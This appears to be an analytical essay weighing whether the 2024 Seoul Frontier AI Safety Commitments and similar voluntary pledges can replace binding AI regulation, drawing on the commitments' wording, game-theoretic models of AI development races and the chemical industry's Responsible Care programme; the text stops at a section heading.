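# Can Voluntary International AI Safety Commitments Replace Binding Regulation?

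## What the UK and South Korea argued, and what companies promised in Seoul

The best-known international promises about the safety of the most powerful AI systems date from May 2024, when sixteen companies from six countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Britain and South Korea hosted the summit together, following a first one at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. On 20 May, the day before the Seoul summit opened, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol published a joint article in Britain's i newspaper and South Korea's JoongAng Ilbo. The Japan Times gave its title as "Only global AI standards can stop a race to the bottom". The companies' commitments were voluntary, and people have argued since then about whether such promises can replace law.

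### The joint article

Sunak and Yoon wrote that AI brings new risks, including deliberate misuse, and that with new models coming out almost every week, "we are still learning where these risks may emerge". They saw significant gaps in existing work on global governance. According to Inquirer's *South Korea and Britain host AI summit with safety top of agenda* (2024), they planned to use the Seoul summit to ask companies to "do more to show how they assess and respond to risk" and to take the next steps towards global standards that would avoid a race to the bottom. They said the technology would speed up, so this work had to as well.

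In a race to the bottom, competitors, such as companies, each lower their safety standards for fear that the others will. Suppose two developers are about to release similar models and one delays for three more months of testing. The other takes the customers in the meantime. Both can foresee this, so both have a reason to cut their tests short, even if they would much rather not. *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, describes companies trying to keep up with rivals by rushing systems to market without adequate safeguards. Miailhe's *Korea's role is essential in slowing down relentless global race in AI* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, both said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that they would welcome a slower pace. Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement"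 to slow down together.

Countries can also race each other. A government that imposes costly safety rules may see developers and investment move to a country without them, or may fear that a rival's army will get better systems first. Both hosts were competing. On the day the article appeared, Yoon's senior secretary for science, Park Sang-ook, said he expected the summit to help South Korea become one of the world's three leading AI nations, according to Daum's *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment to Britain. If he was right, countries have much less reason to compete by avoiding safety rules. But he also said that companies had incentives to compete to build the best models quickest, and that the country should not rely on them to mark their own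 homework.

A common standard is an obvious remedy for either race, since nobody loses ground by running a test that every competitor has to run. But it works only if each competitor expects the others to comply. In the passages that newspapers reported, Sunak and Yoon didn't say whether by "standards" they meant technical norms that companies adopt voluntarily or rules that a regulator enforces. The word "only" in their title shows that they thought global standards were necessary, but it leaves open whether standards without legal force would be enough.

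In one passage, the two leaders leaned away from law, writing that governments can promote innovation by investing in computing infrastructure and research and by refraining from excessive regulation of startups. The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit* has the fullest account of the passage. This is hardly an argument against regulating Google or Microsoft, but it is less clear what it meant for Mistral AI and xAI, which both signed the commitments when they were little more than a year old.

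Three months earlier, Sunak's government had given a fuller answer in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). Ministers called voluntary measures right for the present but wrote that AI "will ultimately require legislative action in every country". They wanted to wait because legislating before anyone understood the risks could hold back useful technology and leave the country slow to adapt. They also argued for binding requirements on the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Ministers would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", which left the timing to their own judgement. Next to that paper, the joint article reads like a case for a stopgap, with common promises serving until legislation followed.

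### Promises, soft law and regulation

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company or government to make, and that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. But a company that advertises a safety practice and then drops it without saying so may still break ordinary laws on advertising or on what firms tell their shareholders.

Soft law is a wider category of declarations, codes and standards that guide conduct without creating legal obligations. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, which leaders from 28 countries and the European Union signed at the 2023 summit. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories called on developers to submit their most advanced models for safety testing. Developers could decline without breaking any law. The pledge ministers made in Seoul to work on shared risk thresholds is also soft law. The UK government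 described it as a first step in a wider push for global standards.

Binding regulation means rules that apply whether or not the regulated party agrees, enforced by an authority that can investigate and penalise. The European Union's AI Act is one example. A company that changes its mind can leave a voluntary commitment by announcing that it has left, but to escape a regulation it has to quit the market, win in court or persuade legislators to change the law.

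### The text that the companies signed

*AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) lists the first sixteen signatories by country. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, adds four companies that joined later: 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia. American and Chinese developers had not signed a shared text like this before, and Sunak said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that it set a precedent for global standards.

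The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), opens with each company's promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. This is the only promise with a deadline. In a safety framework, a company explains how it will measure severe risks from its models and what it will do at set thresholds.

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. A model that was covered in May 2024 is therefore no longer covered once better ones arrive, however much harm it could still cause, and a signatory that falls far enough behind its rivals may have no covered models left.

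Eight numbered paragraphs follow. In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess a model's risks across its whole life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should look at what the model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work. They should also consider results from outside evaluators and from the government of the country where each company has its headquarters.

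Under Paragraph II, each company sets its own risk thresholds, the levels at which it would declare a model's risk intolerable unless it could reduce that risk. The company gets input from "trusted actors", explains how it chose the thresholds and gives examples of situations it would not accept. It then monitors how close its models come to the thresholds. A threshold could be an ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, or an estimated probability of some harm. A closing note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

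Under paragraph III, a company describes its mitigations, the measures that keep risk below the threshold. These might include changing how the model behaves or strengthening security around its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company.

Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise of the eight. The company sets out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a risk threshold, and it continues to develop or release the model only if it assesses that the remaining risk is below that threshold. In the extreme case, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". A company that strictly kept this promise might have to abandon a product after paying for most of its training.

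The other four paragraphs cover maintenance and transparency. Companies promise to keep investing in their ability to do all this and to take account of new science and international standards (V). They promise to adhere to the first five paragraphs and to assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to do so (VI). This accountability is internal, because the people in those roles answer to the company. Companies also promise to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments (VII), and to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in judging the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it (VIII).

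### Where the wording gives way

The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight paragraphs. It qualifies risk assessment before and during training, the use of internal and external evaluations, home governments' input on thresholds, and the sharing of detailed information with governments and other trusted actors. The last three could involve outsiders, but in practice each company decides what is appropriate. The "if at all" in paragraph VIII has a similar effect, because a company that involves no outsiders can keep that promise by saying so.

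Under the preamble, the companies' approaches to meeting the commitments "may evolve" as the science does, provided that they publish the change and their reasons. On a plain reading, a company whose new model has reached a threshold could raise the threshold, post an explanation and still comply. There is a reasonable case for the clause, since methods for testing AI models were immature in 2024 and a fixed threshold might have ended up measuring the wrong thing. Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, praised the flexibility. But the clause doesn't distinguish between changes prompted by better evidence and those prompted by a competitor's launch.

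The promise of transparency also has an exemption, which lets companies withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or would give away sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described this at the time as a limit on the whole promise. The risk part makes some sense, since companies shouldn't publish a detailed account of how a model could help with a weapon. The commercial part is harder to defend, because the company that disclosure would harm also judges how much the public would benefit from it.

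So a company can set its own risk threshold, measure its model against it, judge whether the safeguards are good enough and decide how much of this to publish. The text names no body to monitor these steps and no penalty for skipping them. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, told Jackson that he "didn't see any mention of consequences".

At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, examine their systems before release. In late April 2024, before the Seoul summit, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet provided access. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough given this, and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

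### First reactions, and three positions

Almost everyone quoted in the British government's press release welcomed the commitments, but they disagreed more about what should come next. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, speaking as safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI described how that might happen. He expected the commitments to speed up shared standards, help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, and inform policymaking. On this view, the value of the commitments depends a good deal on whether further steps follow.

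The Center for AI Safety called its newsletter that month "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient". It argued that companies could break their promises without serious repercussions, and that the profit motive would weaken even good intentions. It cited Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former members of OpenAI's board, who had written that AI companies cannot govern themselves. It wanted binding law and suggested starting with computing power. Because advanced chips are scarce, it said, legal duties on chip makers and cloud providers would let governments see who is developing what. Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also asked for regulation, and for institutions that would set limits on behalf of the people AI affects. In a Science paper published as the summit began, 25 leading AI scientists called for stronger government action, according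 to The Star's *World leaders must 'get serious' about AI and its risk, experts warn* (2024).

These two camps are closer than the newsletter's title suggests. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and the newsletter includes company frameworks as a useful layer of defence among several. Both camps eventually want law. They disagree about how much political effort the promises deserve until then, and about the risk that governments will treat the promises as enough.

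The view that really opposes both is that voluntary arrangements are enough, and its most prominent holder turned out to be Sunak. "The right thing to do here is not to regulate," he told the columnist Parmy Olson in November 2025 (Olson, 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). His evidence was that companies such as OpenAI were voluntarily working well with the London researchers who tested their models. This is far from "legislative action in every country", though he could reply that the voluntary testing had gone better than he expected. His successors have kept the arrangement. In the summer of 2026 the testing body, now the AI Security Institute, still had early access to models under voluntary agreements, and the minister responsible, Narayan, told Sandle that he would consider regulation if it came to seem the better option.

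A reader who had studied voluntary commitments in other industries offered a more careful defence in a reply to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The reader argued that companies do suffer for breaking promises, because they look untrustworthy to regulators and their own staff and may face claims for deceptive advertising or misleading shareholders. The reader added that large organisations find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures once these exist, but still thought binding law much stronger. The law firm Freshfields was similarly relaxed about voluntary commitments. Its *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes that they have long been a tool of governance, especially for new technology.

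Critics also complained about who took part. China was invited to the ministers' session but not the leaders' session, and six South Korean civil society groups objected to "an elite club of a few developed countries" setting norms for everyone else.

### Five requirements for a substitute

A promise can replace a law only if it does what people want the law to do. The five requirements below are a tool for analysis, and no government has adopted them. They do not assume that law does better, since a statute with no inspectors would fail the third, and one that lawmakers suspend as soon as someone complains would fail the fifth.

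1. Coverage: the scheme reaches every developer whose models could do the harm. DeepSeek, a major Chinese developer, was absent from METR's list of signatories in early 2025.
2. A definite duty: the wording is clear enough that two fair-minded readers would agree on whether a company had done what it said. "Publish a safety framework before the summit in France" passes this test, and "assess risks during training, as appropriate" does not.
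3. Outside checking: someone with no stake in the product can examine the evidence. Britain's institute can do this for a new model if the developer gives it access in time.
4. A consequence for breach: breaking the promise costs the company more than keeping it. A fine larger than the profit from an early release would count, and a few days of bad press probably would not.
5. Durability under pressure: the promise survives the moment when it becomes expensive. A company that has pledged to hold back a model above its threshold still holds it back in the week after a rival releases an equivalent one.

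## What models of an AI race say about promises and penalties

Whether a company keeps its word in the week after a rival's launch depends a good deal on what it would gain by breaking it. Outsiders can rarely observe that gain, so researchers study it with small mathematical models in which they set the size of the prize and the level of danger, then work out what self-interested developers would do. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents the model most relevant to the Seoul commitments. The promises in this model carry penalties, and much of the result depends on them, so the paper is a weaker endorsement of promises such as those made in Seoul than its title suggests.

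### A race between two developers

Two developers compete to dominate a market with AI, which takes W steps of development. In each round a developer either follows safety precautions (SAFE) or ignores them (UNSAFE). Precautions cost c per round and hold the developer to one step per round. Ignoring them costs nothing and raises the speed to s steps. Both developers sell intermediate products along the way, and they divide a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. Each round therefore brings in:

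| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | b/2 − c | b/(s+1) − c |
| Unsafe developer | sb/(s+1) | b/2 |

Whoever finishes first takes a prize B, and developers who finish together share it. With probability p_r, an unsafe developer suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Han and colleagues compare a developer that is safe in every round with one that never is. Averaged over the rounds of the race, their payoffs are:

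| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s+1) − c |
| Always unsafe | (1−p_r) × [sB/W + sb/(s+1)] | (1−p_r) × [sB/(2W) + b/2] |

The prize is multiplied by s in the bottom row because a faster developer finishes in fewer rounds, so the prize is worth more per round. The top right cell has no prize because a safe developer never beats an unsafe one.

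The paper mostly uses b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. With these values sales hardly matter. They bring in at most 2.4 per round, while the prize is worth 150 per round to a developer that cuts corners and wins alone. Putting four levels of disaster risk into the formulas gives these payoffs per round:

| Disaster risk | Each of two safe developers | Unsafe one facing a safe one | Safe one facing an unsafe one | Each of two unsafe developers |
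|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 121.9 | 0.6 | 61.6 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 76.2 | 0.6 | 38.5 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 45.7 | 0.6 | 23.1 |
| 0.85 | 51 | 22.9 | 0.6 | 11.6 |

Han and colleagues sort races into three zones by risk. Below a risk of 1 − 1/s, here about 0.33, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones, and they treat this risk-taking as welcome innovation. Above 1 − 1/(3s), about 0.78, developers settle on safety without intervention. The dilemma zone is between these two thresholds, where both developers would be better off safe but most end up unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that only this zone needs governance.

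The upper boundary comes from risk dominance, which compares a developer's average payoffs from playing safe and unsafe when its rival is equally likely to do either. At a risk of 0.5, the average is 25.8 for playing safe and 57.4 for playing unsafe. At 0.85, the unsafe average drops to 17.2, below the average for playing safe.

The low-risk zone is somewhat doubtful because it depends on counting income per round. Over the whole race, two safe developers earn 5,100 each, and two unsafe ones earn about 5,133 each if no disaster happens. Risking everything to gain 33 is a bad trade unless finishing a third sooner is valuable in itself, as it might be if another race starts straight away. Counting totals also narrows the range in which cheating on a safe rival is profitable, from risks below about 0.67 to risks below about 0.5. The payoffs include only the developers' own income, so a disaster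 that hurts millions of bystanders counts the same as one that only wipes out a developer's income.

### Dilemmas and coordination problems

At a risk of 0.5, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that ignores precautions gets 76.2 instead of 51 against a safe rival, and 38.5 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. Each developer therefore does better by ignoring precautions whatever the other does, and they end up with 38.5 each when they could have had 51. This is the race to the bottom that Sunak and Yoon warned about. If both developers sign a pledge with no penalty, the payoffs in the table stay the same.

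At 0.85, a developer that abandons a safe agreement sees its payoff fall from 51 to 22.9, so no threat is needed to keep it in the agreement. But if it expects its rival to be unsafe, it gets 11.6 by being unsafe too and 0.6 by staying safe. Mutual safety and mutual recklessness are therefore both stable, and which one the developers reach depends on what they expect of each other. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a rabbit if they doubt the others. A shared public standard may be enough to keep developers safe, since it only has to convince each one that the others will comply.

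In the row for 0.7, a developer that leaves a safe agreement earns less than one that stays, 45.7 against 51. The paper's test still places this race in the dilemma zone, because a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to play safe or unsafe expects more from playing unsafe. With these values, the race changes from a dilemma to a coordination problem at about 0.67, so the part of the dilemma zone above that point may need reassurance more than punishment.

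*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, puts the risk threshold much lower than Han's 0.67. In its model, a mutual pause has a payoff of zero for both sides, and a lone builder gets either the winner's payoff or doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance of doom is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. The thresholds differ largely because a failed developer in Han's model gets a payoff of zero, while in the essay failure dooms everyone, including the developer.

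The essay concludes that a treaty would then need no enforcement, strictly speaking, and that "the hard part is verification and assurance". That would favour voluntary standards and partly answer Amodei's complaint at Davos about enforcement. But this conclusion depends on what the people in charge believe. An executive who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, but puts its probability at 2 per cent, is still in a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a front-runner and a laggard country, also finds that self-interest could lead both countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

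*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar division in a model where two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and danger begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the simple strategies the paper studies. When the danger is high, full-speed racing is no longer stable, but pacing, where the firms hold back to let safety catch up, is. In between, both are stable. In one example, a firm has a small lead over a rival that will never slow down. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit if it pauses for the rival and 0.3448 if it races, so it races, even though both firms would earn more by pacing together.

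### The price of cheating

In a real dilemma, somebody has to make cheating less profitable. The following calculation uses numbers from the paper by Han and colleagues but does not appear in it. At a risk of 0.5, a developer that cheats on a safe rival gains an extra 76.2 − 51 = 25.2 per round, so the expected penalty has to exceed that amount. If an inspector catches one cheat in four, the penalty itself has to exceed 100.8, about twice what an honest developer earns. Raising the chance of detection to one in two halves the penalty needed. Outside checking and a consequence for breach, two of the five requirements, are therefore hard to separate, because a regulator with few inspectors needs very large fines and the law limits how large fines can be.

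The penalty also has to be larger when the risk is smaller. At a risk of 0.4 the gain from cheating rises to 40.4, and at 0.2 to 70.9. Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk, so the most optimistic company in the race is the hardest to deter. A penalty barely large enough to deter a company that estimates the risk at 0.5 would do little to deter one that has convinced itself the risk is 0.2.

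### Voluntary to join, costly to betray

Han and colleagues then let two developers make a commitment before the race starts. If both agree, they commit to playing safe in every round. Either can refuse without punishment. A developer that agrees and then plays unsafe faces a sanction, either from the partner it deceived or from an outside institution. The paper gives the European Union and the United Nations as examples of such institutions.

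The sanction slows the offender. A cut of 1 step per round takes an unsafe developer from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5, half the pace of an honest one, so cheating no longer wins the race. Blocking a release or withdrawing access to computing power would come closer to this sanction than a fine, which would not slow a developer directly.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Each developer follows one of five strategies. Some join a safety agreement and keep their word, and others do the same but also punish cheats, which also slows them down. Some join and cheat. Some stay out and openly play unsafe, and the rest stay out but play safe anyway.

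With a risk of 0.5, honest joiners can spread. A joiner that meets an outsider has no agreement to honour, so it also plays unsafe and both get 38.5. When two honest joiners meet, they get 51 each. Joining therefore lowers a player's payoff only slightly when nobody else has joined (the paper allows for a small deduction per round) and raises it as soon as someone else has. With a risk of 0.2, staying out spreads instead, because two outsiders get 61.6 each and two honest joiners get only 51.

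The alternative is to punish every unsafe developer, whether or not it promised anything. Earlier work on the same race, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), concluded that the race needed additional measures for a better outcome. Han and colleagues find that when punishment is effective and does little harm to the punisher, punishing everyone suppresses risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. When punishment is weak, a lot of unsafe behaviour survives in the dilemma zone. Commitments did better in both zones. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) plots the results for no incentives, blanket sanctions and sanctions only for broken commitments, and reaches the same conclusion.

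This doesn't support pledges like the ones in Seoul. Without the sanction, a developer that joins and cheats gets a payoff of 76.2 against an honest partner, so the original dilemma remains. Even with sanctions, cheats could survive in the simulation when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the offender. Results in the dilemma zone were also weaker when the institution's speed penalty was halved from 1 to 0.5. The abstract calls these agreements "binding", and the paper suggests legal contracts to ensure compliance. Such agreements are much closer to contracts than to voluntary commitments, since only the decision to sign is voluntary.

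The paper doesn't support uniform regulation either, at least when nobody knows how risky the technology is. Its case for commitments is strongest when regulators can't tell the zones apart, because developers then sort themselves by choosing whether to sign. But the objection about over-regulation applies only to the low-risk zone. Anyone who thinks frontier AI is well outside that zone, or who takes harm to the public into account, has much less reason to worry about over-regulation.

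### Developers who never join

In the simulation, outsiders who play unsafe mostly disappear from the dilemma zone because others stop copying them. Outsiders who play safe do well, and in the riskier part of the zone they become the most common type. No one punishes the unsafe outsiders, but they miss out on the payoff of 51 that honest joiners earn with each other, because a joiner drops its own precautions when it meets an outsider. Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes in a variant where honest joiners stay safe even with outsiders.

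It is hard to see how this would work in the actual industry. In the model, every race involves two developers, so a developer that joins the commitment can be safe in one race and unsafe in the next. A company that trains one frontier model and sells it around the world can't take precautions only when it competes with other signatories. If a strong developer stays out, as DeepSeek did with the Seoul commitments, the signatories have to choose between falling behind it and abandoning precautions altogether. The paper says the basic race has the same qualitative lessons with more players, but it leaves commitments among many players for future work.

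Developers that think the risk is low also have the most reason not to sign. A developer that puts the risk at 0.2 expects a payoff of 61.6 from an openly unsafe race and 51 from a safe agreement, so it refuses to sign. A scheme that penalises only broken promises can't sanction such a developer, however good its inspectors are.

### More than two racers

Adding competitors usually makes disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a skill level and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's care is also its probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner with care of 0.7 causes a disaster three times in ten. How much a team gets when a rival wins without causing a disaster depends on the team's "enmity", which runs from 0 (it doesn't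 mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The paper's formulas give a 42 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 67 per cent with five, if skill varies between 0 and 2, enmity is at its maximum and every team knows the others' skill. Halving the enmity cuts the two-team risk to 23 per cent. But extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak and desperate team is then less likely to win.

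Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and find that adding firms increases both speed and danger. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar result and calls these conditions the "suicide region".

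Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm in an AI race can credibly commit to going slower and more safely, its rivals should slow down too, possibly to everyone's benefit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a related case and gets less encouraging results. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule that binds all three labs stretches this period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6 per cent. If only one lab goes slowly, the other two reduce the share of their computing power that they spend on research from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk then falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the one under the binding rule.

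In Gan's model, a promise by all three labs to slow down doesn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan finds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race, because the companies committed to safety audits but not to any limit on speed. More safety work would still reduce the risk in the model. If every lab raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk falls to 54 per cent, even though the labs use some of the extra safety to go faster.

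Gan took the 75 per cent starting risk from a published scenario and adjusted the model so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, so these percentages are not forecasts. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a much smaller reduction in absolute terms. The finding that a rule for everyone works better than restraint by one lab seems more trustworthy than either set of figures.

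Rivals might not slow down at all. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint makes the others speed up when the labs are nearly level and the prize is small compared with what else a lab stands to keep. Bueno de Mesquita's result requires a credible commitment, which a safety framework is unlikely to provide if the lab that wrote it can revise it by publishing a reason. He also concludes that companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because common rules relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

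### When rivals can see each other's progress

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about teams' skill can increase the danger, so outside checking that reveals it could make a race less safe. With two teams and the same values as before, the risk is zero if nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. It rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own skill, and to 42 per cent if everything is public. Seeing a rival close behind gives the leader a reason to cut corners on safety. When enmity between the teams is low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but complete ignorance is never worse than either.

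Fudenberg and Koh reach almost the opposite conclusion, because the firms in their model can react to each other. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of care only once, so information about a rival can only affect how reckless it decides to be. When firms watch each other continuously, each knows that if it speeds up, its rival will notice and do the same. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which rivals can't see it. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a lasting lead before anyone responds. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten the delay.

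This is the better guide to frontier AI, where companies constantly release new models and adjust to one another. It also suggests that rivals learn too little, too late from a safety framework published once a year. But transparency can make things worse here too. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can stop permanently, and each would prefer to stop second. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement to stop early, though still faster monitoring restores it. If trust is very low, both firms race until disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also reports that verification slows a race during development but destabilizes it near the end.

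In all these models, the players know the risk, or at least a formula for it. Real companies' estimates of the danger differ by large factors, and they have no record of catastrophes to learn from. The lack of such a record also makes imitation, which drives the results of Han and colleagues, a doubtful assumption. Copying whoever earns more makes sense when a hundred developers run many races and see some races end badly, but there are only a few frontier companies, and the reckless ones look successful until a disaster happens.

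Experiments give some evidence of how people play these races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a two-company race to more companies. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and each unsafe choice adds to a company's risk of losing everything. Language models showed "extreme policies", as the paper's full title puts it, while people were more varied. This variety is hard to reconcile with any theory in which everyone follows one rule. A review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), criticises existing models more broadly for neglecting the social context of AI development. It adds that development need not behave like an arms race if institutions and markets favour cooperation, for instance through shared safety benchmarks or joint testing.

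### Competing upwards

Competition can also raise standards. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, called this the "California effect" because other places came to adopt California's strict limits on car emissions. When a government with a large, rich market sets a tough rule for products, foreign manufacturers have to meet it to sell there. Once they have paid to redesign the product, they lose little by selling the same version elsewhere. They may even want their own government to adopt the rule, since it would handicap local competitors that haven't made the investment. In their introduction to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a collection of essays on how globalisation affects regulation, Vogel and Kagan (2002) noted that virtually all scholars who have examined the question challenge the common expectation that global competition will produce a race to the bottom.

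The evidence for a California effect is better for some products than for regulation in general. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found that developing countries that export cars and parts to countries with stricter emission standards tend to have stricter standards too. But *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) looked at what American states spent on reducing pollution of all kinds between 1977 and 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. The essays in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* found movement towards stricter standards, but also continued differences between countries.

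*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the idea to the European Union's AI rules, then only a proposal. It distinguishes between companies applying European rules to their products worldwide and other governments copying those rules into law, and treats both as matters of degree. If either happens, a government that regulates AI first may lose less than it fears, which weakens one of the main arguments for waiting until everyone agrees.

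This is a poor argument for relying on promises because the upward pressure in Vogel's account starts with a law. Carmakers met California's limits because they couldn't sell cars there otherwise, but a developer that ignores the Seoul commitments can still sell in Seoul. The pressure also acts at the point of sale, which suits cars because they do no harm on the road until someone buys them. An AI company can train a dangerous model, use it internally or have its weights stolen without ever offering it for sale in the jurisdiction that made the rule.

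## What voluntary schemes and treaties achieved in other fields

In the race models, a promise without a penalty fails whenever a party gains by breaking it. Other industries have made such promises for decades, and their results can be checked against this prediction. The best evidence comes from American chemical companies, because the law has required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not they had promised to reduce them.

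### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to repair its reputation. In October 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

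Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set out what companies should do but let each company decide what to achieve. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by saving paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result to the association with its chief executive's signature. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote. One member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Seoul commitments have much the same design, since companies choose their own thresholds.

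Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists the dangers of a voluntary scheme: bad performers may join to hide among good ones, members may sign and then fail to do what they agreed to, and each company may leave it to the others to protect the industry's reputation.

To see whether this had happened, King and Lenox followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and branch of the industry. They compared members of the association with every chemical company outside it. Only 130 companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third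 of the factories.

Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The second finding is less certain, because the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme had made members worse, but more confident that it hadn't made them improve any faster.

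The industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the decade, but most of the acceleration happened outside the programme. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members. The industry total alone could therefore have made the programme look like a success. King and Lenox suggest that outside pressure may have shifted to the companies that hadn't joined. If so, membership protected companies from the pressure that was leading others to improve.

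### The selection problem

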